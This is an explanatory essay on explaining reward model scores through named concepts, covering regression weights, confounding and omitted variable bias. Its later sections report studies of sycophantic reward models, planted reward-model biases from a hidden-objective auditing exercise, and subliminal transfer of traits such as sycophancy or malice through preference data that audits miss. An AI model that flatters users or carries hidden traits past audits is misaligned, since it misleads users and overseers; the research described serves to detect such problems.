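# Hidden drivers of reward model preferences: omitted variables in explanations built from named concepts

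## Reward models and explanations built from named concepts

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called the reward or score, that estimates how well people would like the response. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can easily say which of two answers they prefer, so developers train a reward model on many such choices and then use it to score any text. Most reward models are large language models with billions of parameters, and the scores they return, such as 3.1 for one answer and 1.4 for another, don't explain why one answer is rated higher.

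Researchers therefore explain the scores through concepts. A concept is a property of a response that people can name and measure, such as length, politeness or the use of headings. An explanation's concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts it may use. A typical finding is that a model rewards headings. Such a finding can be badly misleading when the vocabulary omits something that affects the score. How misleading it is depends on where the score comes from and what kind of evidence supports the explanation.

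### From choices to scores

The standard recipe, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, starts from an ordinary language model and adds a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices:

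probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the real choice. A pair that the model orders correctly and confidently therefore hardly changes the parameters, while a confident mistake changes them a lot.

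The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change any prediction either. Training therefore does not determine whether a response that scores 3.1 on a cooking question is better than one that scores 2.0 on a legal question. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that a single score has no clear meaning outside a comparison, which is a good reason to explain differences between responses to one prompt rather than raw scores across many.

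The penalty also doesn't depend on why the person made the choice. Any feature of the text that helps predict the choice will lower the penalty, whether or not it influenced the person. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) make this point in *What's In My Human Feedback?* about the features they found in preference data, which a model can learn even if they don't cause people's choices.

After training, the reward model replaces the human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure repeatedly makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A simpler use is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Either way, whatever raises the score tends to become more common in what users read. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), who measure in *RATE*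 how reward models respond to attributes of text, consider it unclear how such a sensitivity carries over to a language model trained on the score. The claim in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) that the language model inherits a reward model's wrong preferences exactly is probably too strong.

### Four ways to explain a score by concepts

The most familiar method is regression. An analyst measures every concept in many scored responses, then finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the concepts best fit the scores. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this with human ratings, but the arithmetic is the same for a reward model. They computed twelve text features for 29,347 responses by 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length (roughly, the typical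 distance of an answer from the average) was associated with 5.56 more points. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with 1.93 more points, and in refusal language with 2.14 fewer. Phrases of caution had a weight of almost zero.

Each of these figures is a regression weight, the difference in rating that the regression predicts between two responses that differ on one feature and match on every other feature in the regression. The two texts can still differ in ways the regression leaves out, and those differences cause much of the trouble with such weights.

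A second number, R², describes the regression as a whole. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions reproduce, from 0 if they do no better than always guessing the average to 1 if they are perfect. Chen and colleagues got an R² of 0.195 using only the language model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. Adding seven text features that they had designed to match qualities in a survey, such as coherence, raised this to 0.226. Adding instead five features that the survey had left out, including length and formatting, raised it to 0.231. Adding all twelve raised it to 0.256. The separate gains add up to 0.067, but the joint gain is only 0.061 because the two groups of features overlap slightly, and no calculation on these data can assign the shared part to one group or the other.

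The same technique works when the outcome is a choice instead of a score, except that the regression predicts the probability of the choice. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression that ranks the models. With these features included, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest weight of the style features.

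One can build a reward model from labelled parts instead of explaining a finished one. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) trained one network to score each response on ten concepts, including helpfulness, verbosity and safety, and another to produce a weight for each concept from the prompt. The reward is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights, so every part of it comes from a named concept. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) contains a simpler example, a linear preference model over 50 automatically discovered features, in which "is structured with clear, distinct sections" has a weight of 0.206. Such designs show only how the scores combine into a reward. As Jiang and colleagues object, splitting a reward into aspects does not explain why the model gave a response its score on each aspect, and a network's "helpfulness"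 score may depend on much besides helpfulness.

Some methods find the features first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents a model's internal state, or a numerical summary of a text, as a small number of active features drawn from a large stock. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used an SAE to find the features that raise or lower the reward in an existing preference model with seven billion parameters. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the SAE inside the reward model itself. In their larger version, a response activates 192 of 65,536 features, and the score is the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight. They then had GPT-4o describe features from the texts that activate them. It described feature 58353, which has a small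 positive weight, as "Calculations and programming". Some features activate too rarely for anyone to describe them, but they also have weights.

The last method does not use the weights. It edits a response so that one concept changes, then compares the new score with the original. Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with a student who asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The higher-scoring answer recommends revising bonding types and practising with a friend, while the lower-scoring one vaguely suggests a book. Making the better answer vaguer lowers its score but leaves it ahead. Changing its advice from practising with a friend to copying from the friend drops it below the other answer, so harmlessness rather than helpfulness decides this comparison. Their full method edits responses along fifteen such attributes, all chosen in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) notes that a fixed list of attributes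 can reveal preferences only along dimensions somebody already thought of. The same limitation applies to a regression on a fixed list.

### Confounding

Suppose an analyst tests whether a reward model favours cheerful responses by comparing the average scores of cheerful and gloomy ones, and the gloomy responses happen to contain more typos. Reber and colleagues use this example to show that the comparison mixes the effect of typos with the effect of sentiment, and can suggest a large effect of sentiment even when the model does not respond to sentiment at all. A property that is correlated with the concept under study and also affects the score is called a confounder. Collecting more responses of the same kind does not help, because the gloomy ones will still contain more typos.

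An analyst who knows about the typos can control for them by adding a typo count to the regression. The weight on sentiment then rests on comparisons between responses with similar numbers of typos. If typos are not in the vocabulary, their effect stays in the weight on sentiment, and nothing in the output shows this. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own style weights. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so an apparent preference for length may partly reflect a preference for sound reasoning. Arena gave the same warning about a later version of the regression that also controlled for sentiment.

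### What "the model rewards headings" can mean

The sentence has at least three readings, and papers on reward models do not always make clear which one they intend:

1. Among the responses examined, those with headings score higher.
2. Adding headings to a response, with no other change, raises its score.
3. Somewhere inside the model there is a representation of headings, and the model uses it in computing the score.

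A collection of scored responses is enough to show that headings predict higher scores in that collection and in others like it. Movva and colleagues report a similar result for human votes in Chatbot Arena, where answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher at equal length. They note in a footnote that they cannot be sure these features cause people's choices. That uncertainty hardly matters for forecasting votes on similar answers, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know what would happen if a chatbot started putting headings on every answer.

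Testing the claim about adding headings requires pairs of texts that differ only in their headings, or a regression that omits no relevant variable. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined both human and model preferences for lists. In a sample of the data behind four reward models, where one response used lists and the other did not, human annotators had chosen the one with lists 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers into list form, and the preference models they tested favoured the list version in 89.5% of cases. These percentages are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the models exaggerate a mild human preference. The annotators chose between answers that differed in many ways at once, whereas the models compared near-copies, where even a tiny bonus for lists would decide every case. The 89.5%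 figure shows that lists nearly always raise the score, but measuring by how much requires the average change in score.

Even with well-made edits, the average effect of an attribute can depend on which responses are included. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect of adding an attribute to responses that lack it from the effect of removing it from responses that have it, and these can differ substantially. For example, headings may greatly increase the reward for a long, disorganized answer but have no effect on the reward for a two-line one.

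Testing the claim about the model's internals requires examining them. This is easier than in a chatbot because the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final internal state, so it can be divided exactly into contributions from the model's layers. This division shows what went into the sum, but not what would happen if a part changed. Nadaf compared contributions with causal effects in two widely used open reward models by listing the contribution of each of 64 components, then swapping each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected response and recording the change in score. The two rankings did not agree. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. The last layers contributed most to the sum, yet in one case swapping them barely changed the score, while swapping the earliest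 layers changed it enormously. The test used only three response pairs per model, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they are enough to show that a large contribution does not prove causal importance. To show that a model computes with headings, one would need both a representation that tracks headings and an experiment in which changing that representation changes the score.

In practice, one of these readings can be true while another is false. Headings may predict high scores only because careful writers use them, in which case adding them to a careless answer won't raise its score. Adding headings may raise scores even in a collection where they don't predict scores, if the answers with headings happen to be worse in other ways. And a model may give higher scores to texts with headings because it responds to something broader, such as visual tidiness, without representing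 headings as such. A regression weight always supports the predictive reading. People usually want to use it to claim that adding headings raises scores, but it supports that claim only to the extent that the vocabulary includes everything else that affects the score and correlates with headings.

### How a reward model differs from the people economists study

Economists have long worried about missing variables, mostly in data about people. When they estimate what a year of schooling adds to wages, they can observe each worker only with the schooling that worker had, not with a year less. People are also inconsistent. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes human preferences as drifting during and after labelling, depending on context and framing, and sometimes being intransitive at high complexity, so that a person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each person also answers few questions.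 The participants that Chen and colleagues studied held a median of six conversations each, too few to estimate one person's weights well, even though the differences between people were stable.

A reward model has none of these limits. It is a fixed function that always gives the same prompt and response the same score, apart from rounding in the hardware. (This is less true of the language models that some developers prompt to act as judges. Their verdicts can vary from run to run, and Lambert mentions setting the sampling randomness to zero as a common way to reduce the variance.) Part of the unexplained variation in a regression on human ratings comes from the raters' inconsistency, but in a regression on a reward model's score, practically all of the residual, the part that the vocabulary leaves unexplained, comes from the texts. Either a concept is missing, or the analyst measured one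 badly, or the concepts combine in some way other than simple addition.

An auditor can also use the model to score as many texts as the computing budget allows, including texts that nobody would write. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a small example, using a question about the capital of Italy. The bare answer "Rome" scored highest. "It is Rome", a version with a correct remark about the Eternal City, and versions with a wrong addition such as "Rome, GA" all scored lower. Testing each variant takes one more run of the model, whereas a labour economist has no comparable way to test what determines a worker's wage.

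An auditor with the right tools can read and alter every intermediate number in a model whose weights are public, but Nadaf notes that such tools cannot be used on the proprietary reward models in the leading laboratories' training pipelines. Jiang and colleagues edit a response and score it again, which only requires someone willing to run the model and return the scores.

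## What it means for a driver to have no name

Suppose a vocabulary contains length, politeness and the number of headings. Two answers to the same question each have 180 words and two headings and are equally polite, but a reward model scores one 2.4 and the other 1.9. The vocabulary cannot explain the half-point difference, because the answers do not differ on anything in it. An unnamed driver is the other property of the text that causes the difference.

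To put this exactly, write c(x, y) for the values of all the concepts in the vocabulary for a response y to a prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. The vocabulary is sufficient if

r(x, y) = r(x, y′) whenever c(x, y) = c(x, y′)

and an unnamed driver is any property of the text that makes this fail. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use a similar condition, which they call latent sufficiency, in a theory of human preferences. They assume that some set of features captures everything about a prompt and response that affects the reward. In that general form the assumption is easy to meet, because the features could be as detailed as the text itself. It becomes a strong assumption once every feature has to be a concept with a name and a measurement. SAE features don't avoid the problem, since they never rebuild a model's internal state completely.

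Whether a driver is unnamed depends on the list of concepts, not on how well a particular regression fits. Adding a concept to the list can turn an unnamed driver into a named one without any change to the reward model. If headings raise the reward only in long answers, a regression that adds separate bonuses for length and headings will fit badly. But two answers with the same length and headings will still get the same score, so the list needs no new concept and the regression only needs a term for the interaction between length and headings.

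### What is easily mistaken for an unnamed driver

Annotators sometimes click on the wrong answer or change their minds, which adds noise to the training data. A finished reward model is a fixed function, so this noise cannot explain why it scores two matched answers differently, but it can explain how the model acquired a driver. For example, if careless clicks happened to favour answers that began with "Certainly", the model may have learned a small bonus for that word, and that bonus is now part of the function.

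Bad measurement is harder to rule out. If an analyst scores politeness from 1 to 5, two answers that both get a 4 may still differ in politeness, and the reward may depend on that difference. In that case, the concept is already on the list but needs to be measured better. The analyst can check by scoring politeness again on a finer scale or with a different judge. If the unexplained difference in reward between matched answers shrinks, at least part of it came from measurement.

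Hidden facts about annotators are a separate case, because the reward model receives only the prompt and the response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a population in which medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer detailed answers because of their profession. Expertise then influences both which texts people see and which they choose, so it confounds the preference data. It can affect a score only through traces in the text, such as jargon or an expert's way of asking. An auditor needs those traces in the vocabulary of named concepts to explain the scores, and also needs to know who the annotators were to find out whether the scores serve non-experts badly.

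### Drivers that nobody has listed

Many unnamed drivers are easy to name, but nobody thought to include them. *Diff Mining* (2026) reprints a list of 52 reward model biases that Marks and colleagues invented in 2025 for an exercise in finding a model's hidden objective. In this list, reward models favour Spanish responses that contain a colour word, Korean responses that put every sentence in its own paragraph, and German responses that ask the user for a tip. A reward model with the Spanish bias could give different rewards to two Spanish descriptions of a car that match on length, politeness and headings, because only one of them calls the car red. Adding "Spanish response with a colour word" to the vocabulary would explain the gap.

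In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models, including the leader of a widely used benchmark, and varied the position of the correct answer among several options. Position affected all five models, with deviations of 2 to 28% between positions. Researchers had studied this bias in chatbots for years, but not in reward models. An audit that listed only style and content would have missed it, even though it is easy to describe.

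### Drivers that need a long description

Other drivers have descriptions that are too long to use as concepts, or that make sense only in combination with something else. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose best level is higher for a summary than for creative writing. Cutting a fifth of the words may therefore raise the reward of a summary and lower that of a story. If the vocabulary contains conciseness but not the type of task, we cannot use it to predict which will happen, and a single weight for conciseness describes neither case. This is easy to fix for two types of task, but with hundreds of kinds of prompt, each with its own best level, the full description is a table too long to use as a concept.

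The preference for particular models' style, which Fein and colleagues also measured, is a more troublesome case. Any language model assigns a probability to a given text, so one can calculate how typical a response is of, say, Llama 3.1. But a text may be typical of Llama simply because it is ordinary. Fein and colleagues therefore used ten language models and calculated, for each model m:

style score = log-probability per byte under m − median of the same quantity under the other nine

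A high score means that the response is more typical of language model m than of the others. Across 4,800 responses to prompts from real users, the rank correlation between this score and the reward had an average size of about 0.1 for each of the five reward models. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Squaring these figures suggests that the score accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4 to 16% for those individual models.

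These raw correlations don't control for length, formatting or correctness. If Qwen models use more headings than Gemma models, a bonus for headings will look like a preference for Qwen's style. So the share due to an unnamed driver may be much smaller than 16%.

Related work on whether language models acting as judges favour their own writing also suggests caution. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that judges showed no detectable extra preference for their own text, and describes the effect in earlier studies as real but small, variable and largely due to style. In one of those studies, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. In another, most of strong judges' self-preference on checkable tasks was justified because their answers were right. A third study compared 20 judges on answers of equal quality and found that eight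 favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them.

Still, the style score shows how a driver can have a label but no useful description. "More typical of Qwen2.5-7B than of nine other models" is short, and a computer can measure it, so an analyst could put it into a regression. But it doesn't tell a writer which words to change, and a human reader cannot check it.

A driver can also be easy to name but hard to remove. Fein and colleagues looked for the direction in a reward model's internal state that separates, for example, verbose answers from concise ones, and then subtracted it. This reduced the biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and position, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within a point of 70.1%. The method failed for sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's suggestion, because any reduction in agreement with wrong users also reduced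 agreement with right ones or had some other drawback. Fein and colleagues also classify style sensitivity as resistant to removal. Yet sycophancy has an ordinary name and is easy to demonstrate. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it in 24 to 63% of questions, all of which they otherwise got right.

### Drivers without visible content

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, may produce drivers that have no name. They had a language model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. The biased model wrote the training text in that experiment, whereas a reward model only scores text. The question for reward models is therefore whether a trait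 can pass through choices or scores alone.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) studied a judge's choices between number sequences. A neutral copy of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the sequences, and a second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, judged them. The researchers trained the first copy on the resulting preference labels, mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained one model on the same labels with winners and losers swapped, and another on labels from a neutral judge.

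With DPO, the gap between the original and swapped labels was about 13 on the study's preference scale for cats and for lions, but only 1.4 for pandas. The model trained on the original labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the model trained on the swapped labels did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no effect. A second round of DPO weakened the effect for all three animals.

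The result also depended on an unusual judge, whose preferences the researchers calculated by taking its internal probabilities and subtracting those of a neutral judge. When the judge instead stated its choice in text, as most judges do, the results were weak or went in the opposite direction. When the judge was an ordinary model given the animal instruction, the original labels beat the swapped ones on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge that had acquired the preference through training did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

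In October, *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) addressed one of these limitations by using a judge's full score. In its setting, subtracting a neutral judge's score would have removed at least 96% of what judges contribute, leaving the trait unusually exposed. The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each student wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge built from the same model scored them by the probability it assigned to them. The student then learned by reinforcement which of its attempts had scored best. Kim and Choi paired every run with another whose judge preferred a different animal, so that changes common to both runs would cancel.

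The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. Two failed a check on the format of the texts before any judging. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student moved toward the judge's animal, with the expected share of false discoveries held to 5%. The effects were small, changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% on average between the paired runs. The animal that students actually named shifted in only two of the twelve combinations tested for this, and the evidence for those shifts is weak after correcting for the twelve tests.

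The best evidence that the scores carried the trait comes from an intervention. In two combinations, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. Overall, the students changed as much as before, but the transfer disappeared. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family or with larger judges.

They also tried judges instructed to value being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, six of twelve combinations had shifted clearly, two of them in the direction opposite to the judge's. Where the students' implied choices followed the judge, they moved by at most one percentage point.

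Neither study trained a reward model on human choices, so they show what labels and scores can transmit, not what existing reward models contain. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary practice because it studied the published training data of the open model OLMo 3 7B. During DPO, the rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32%.

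In about half of the pairs in that data, the preferred answer comes from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model is 22.5 times as likely to give in. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Yet the preferred answers did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible, out of about 260,000, did not help.

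So an auditor who read these pairs would have found nothing, even with "agrees with the user" in the vocabulary. Blank and colleagues point out that the reward that best fits such labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the large model and its probability under the small one. Fein and colleagues measured nearly the same quantity, but with nine rival models instead of one. A driver that is invisible in any single response can therefore have a fairly simple, if unhelpful, description across the whole dataset.

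Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation of how this is possible. They start from the observation that a language model's log-probabilities are approximately products of two vectors:

log P(response | instruction, prompt) ≈ ψ(prompt, response) · φ(instruction)

If so, almost every response leans slightly toward or away from any given behaviour, whatever the response is about. The leaning is the small change in the response's log-probability when the model is instructed to behave that way. Suppose each pair in a dataset leans toward a behaviour by 0.02, on a scale where unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 1. This is too small to notice in one pair, but over 25,000 pairs the leanings add up to 500, while the unrelated variation largely cancels and typically adds up to about 158. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected pairs that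 leaned toward answering in Spanish from ordinary preference data with no Spanish in it, and the model trained on those pairs answered in Spanish. Such effects also passed between different model families, unlike Kim and Choi's.

### Is the name missing, or has nobody found it?

Every driver has a description in a trivial sense, because the reward model's parameters describe it. "Unnameable" can therefore only mean that no description of the driver is short enough for people to use. This is very hard to show, because a failed search proves little about the descriptions it didn't cover.

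Some of the drivers that seem to have no content are ordinary once one knows where to look. Kim and Choi found that the judges scoring invented words favoured strings that shared letters with the name of their animal. The judges scoring numbers had a bias toward larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal in their instructions. An auditor who had listed "average size of the numbers", which is easy to measure, would have captured part of the driver. Someone reading the numbers can see how large they are, but not that a preference for an animal lies behind their size.

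*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method that looks for that hidden cause by searching for the instruction that would make a dataset most probable. SALVE first finds a sequence of vectors that has this effect when used in place of the instruction. It then has the model put those vectors into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. On number lists from models with a favourite animal, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the animal. Seven other search methods, which don't have the model put anything into words, named it in none of their runs. An older method that does use the model this way named it in 17 of 20.

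They also proved that, under mild conditions, the true instruction fits unlimited and unfiltered data better than any other instruction does. The information is therefore in the data, even when no single example contains it. SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had not changed the student trained on them.

The results extend to preference data. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 pairs from a public collection to encourage either sycophancy or malice. For almost all of the five models they tried, at least one of three runs recovered an instruction from which a separate auditing model could usually guess the trait. Random pairs from the same collection almost always gave generic instructions. The recovered instructions also contain invented material, such as a warning about being very judgmental about carbs in an instruction to give only compliments.

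This success came soon after a failure on the same kind of data. In August, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) reported in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that they had searched models' internal activity and gradients for the hidden preference, but could not find it in number lists from a model with a written instruction. They also found that adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer, by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. The link between an animal and certain numbers therefore seems to be largely an accident of a model's parameters, with no meaning that a person could work out. The model itself can still help to decode the link, and SALVE relies on it to do so.

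Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, provides evidence on the other side. Madl trained students on a sycophantic teacher's outputs while excluding the words of agreement and correction from the training signal. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four kinds of audit missed it in two model families. An audit of the finished student could detect the change when the preference was about a single named thing. These results show that a driver can go undetected by several reasonable searches, but the audits predate SALVE, so we don't know whether SALVE would find it.

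In these laboratory cases, then, drivers seemed "unnameable" mostly because the search had not yet found their names. I would not extend that conclusion to reward models in general. One reason is that a recovered name may be useless as a concept. Knowing that a judge was instructed to love cats does not let anyone rate a list of numbers for its resemblance to cats, and only a model's probabilities can do that.

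The more serious reason is that the experimenters had planted a short instruction to be found. A quirk that a reward model picks up from hundreds of thousands of human choices may not come from any short instruction, and a single recovered instruction is likely to capture only the strongest effects in a dataset. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to have a hidden effect, and they say the next step is to study cases like the one Blank and colleagues found in real training data.

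## How an omitted driver distorts the weight of a named concept

A regression that omits a driver leaves part of the reward unexplained. If the driver tends to occur with a named concept, the regression also adds some of the driver's effect to that concept's weight. A standard formula in econometrics gives the exact amount.

### The omitted variable formula

Suppose the reward r depends on a named concept M and an unnamed driver U. An analyst who could measure both would fit

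r = a + βM + γU + e

where β is the weight on M, γ is the effect of U, a is a constant and e is a remainder that is uncorrelated with M and U. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, call this the long regression. The analyst cannot measure U, so in practice they fit the short regression, which contains only M.

To see what the short regression finds, split U into a part that goes along with M and a part that doesn't:

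U = d + δM + v

The slope δ is the amount by which U rises on average when M rises by one unit, d is a constant, and v is uncorrelated with M. Putting this into the long regression gives

r = (a + γd) + (β + γδ)M + (γv + e)

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with M, so the short regression gives M a weight of β + γδ. In words:

short weight = long weight + (effect of the omitted driver) × (slope of that driver on the concept)

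The product at the end is the omitted variable bias. It is zero if U has no effect on the reward, or if U neither rises nor falls with M.

With several concepts in the vocabulary, the same formula applies, but the slope is now the weight on M in a regression of U on all the named concepts. This is roughly how much U rises with M among responses that match on every other named concept. If U is correlated with headings only because long answers have more of both, controlling for length removes the bias in the weight on headings but not the bias in the weight on length. Each concept has its own slope, so one missing driver can push some weights up and others down.

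The sign of the bias is the product of two signs, as the textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) puts it:

| Effect of U on the reward | How U moves with M | Short weight on M |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Same direction | Too high |
| Raises it | Opposite direction | Too low |
| Lowers it | Same direction | Too low |
| Lowers it | Opposite direction | Too high |

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) probably contains a case of the first row. Scale AI ranks chatbots by asking users to choose between two answers, and its regression gave longer loading times a positive weight, which implies that users prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a wait with a more thorough answer, but says that an unobserved confounder could also be responsible. If slower answers are better in some way that nobody measured, the weight on loading time is too high.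 The regression already accounts for each chatbot's overall strength, so the missing quality would have to vary between answers by the same chatbot.

### A constructed example

The following example is constructed. Let M be the amount of Markdown formatting in a response, such as headings, bold text and lists. Let U be an unnamed driver, perhaps some kind of care in the writing that is on nobody's list. Both are standardised, which means that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The reward is

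r = −0.3M + 1.0U

Adding one standard deviation of formatting to a response, with no other change, therefore lowers its reward by 0.3. Because both variables are standardised, the slope of U on M equals their correlation, and the short weight on formatting is

−0.3 + 1.0 × 0.6 = +0.3

An analyst who measured only formatting would report that the model rewards it. The explanation has the wrong sign.

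The variance of the reward is 0.3² + 1.0² − 2 × 0.3 × 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.73. The short regression explains 0.3² = 0.09 of this, so its R² is 0.09 / 0.73 = 0.123. The analyst can see from this R² that the vocabulary misses most of what moves the reward, but not that the sign is wrong. A second constructed reward model is r = 0.3M + 0.8W, where W is a standardised driver uncorrelated with formatting. Its reward variance, short weight and R² are the same as in the first model, at 0.73, +0.3 and 0.123. If all the variables follow normal distributions, no analysis of formatting and reward alone can distinguish the two models, even though adding formatting lowers the reward in the first and raises it in the second.

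Looking for a pattern in the residuals won't help either, because least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression, always leaves them uncorrelated with every concept in the regression, whether or not a confounder is missing.

The short weight also depends on the audit distribution, the prompts and responses on which the analyst examines the model. If the correlation between M and U were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the short weight would be zero. If they were uncorrelated, it would be −0.3, the correct value. Two careful audits of the same reward model could therefore produce weights with opposite signs.

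Such reversals also occur in real data. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) describes a model that predicts the winners of horse races. One of its variables is a horse's average finishing position in past races, where a higher number means worse results. The variable's weight was −0.32, as expected, but it became +0.65 when the model also included an estimate of each horse's ability. The new weight doesn't mean that finishing badly helps a horse win, because it compares horses of equal estimated ability, and that estimate overlaps with past results. Adding a variable changes the comparison, so the weight from a longer regression isn't automatically the one an analyst wants.

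### Why a larger sample does not help

As with the cheerful and gloomy responses, collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the bias. In the constructed example, 100 responses would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.46 for the weight on formatting, and a million would narrow it to about 0.298 to 0.302. Both intervals exclude the correct value of −0.3, although the narrower one looks much more convincing.

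A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem either. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, when the effects of included and omitted variables are additive, a model fitted without the omitted variables picks up whatever part of their effect it can predict from the included ones. In simulations with images, this bias remained as the training set grew, and it was larger when the omitted variable had a stronger effect.

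In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) found a similar persistence in synthetic data where a hidden variable had contaminated the concept measurements. Their method reduces the error but assumes the hidden variable is unrelated to the outcome. An unnamed driver affects the reward by definition, so the method does not apply to it.

A different kind of data would help, such as a measurement of U or responses in which formatting varies independently of U. Choosing what to measure takes knowledge of the subject. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues this about hiring assessments, where only someone who knows the job can tell whether the data omit a factor such as the supervision a worker received.

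### Regressions on choices

Many analyses use choices instead of scores. For example, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimates the effect of each feature with a logistic regression of the choice on that feature, controlling only for length. A logistic regression predicts the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other. Omitting a driver that is correlated with the concept biases the concept's weight here too, but omitting an uncorrelated driver can also change the weight.

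Suppose people choose between a response and a fixed opponent according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Formatting adds 1 point to the response's lead. An unnamed driver adds or subtracts 2 points with equal probability, whether or not the response has formatting.

| | Driver adds 2 | Driver subtracts 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability without formatting | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Win probability with formatting | 95% | 27% | 61% |

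Within each column, formatting raises the log-odds by 1. An analyst who doesn't know about the driver sees only the averages, which are 50% without formatting and 61% with it. These correspond to log-odds of 0 and about 0.45, so the short regression gives formatting a weight of about 0.45 instead of 1. The weight is smaller because a probability close to 100% can't rise much further, so an extra point of log-odds raises it less for responses that are already far ahead.

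Statisticians call this noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an extreme case in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10, but multiplies the odds calculated from the average probabilities by only about 1.6. This gap appears even in a perfectly randomised trial of any size. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) calls the difference a bias, whereas Daniel and colleagues treat the two numbers as correct measures of different things. In the example above, 0.45 correctly describes the average win rates but understates how much formatting adds to a response's lead.

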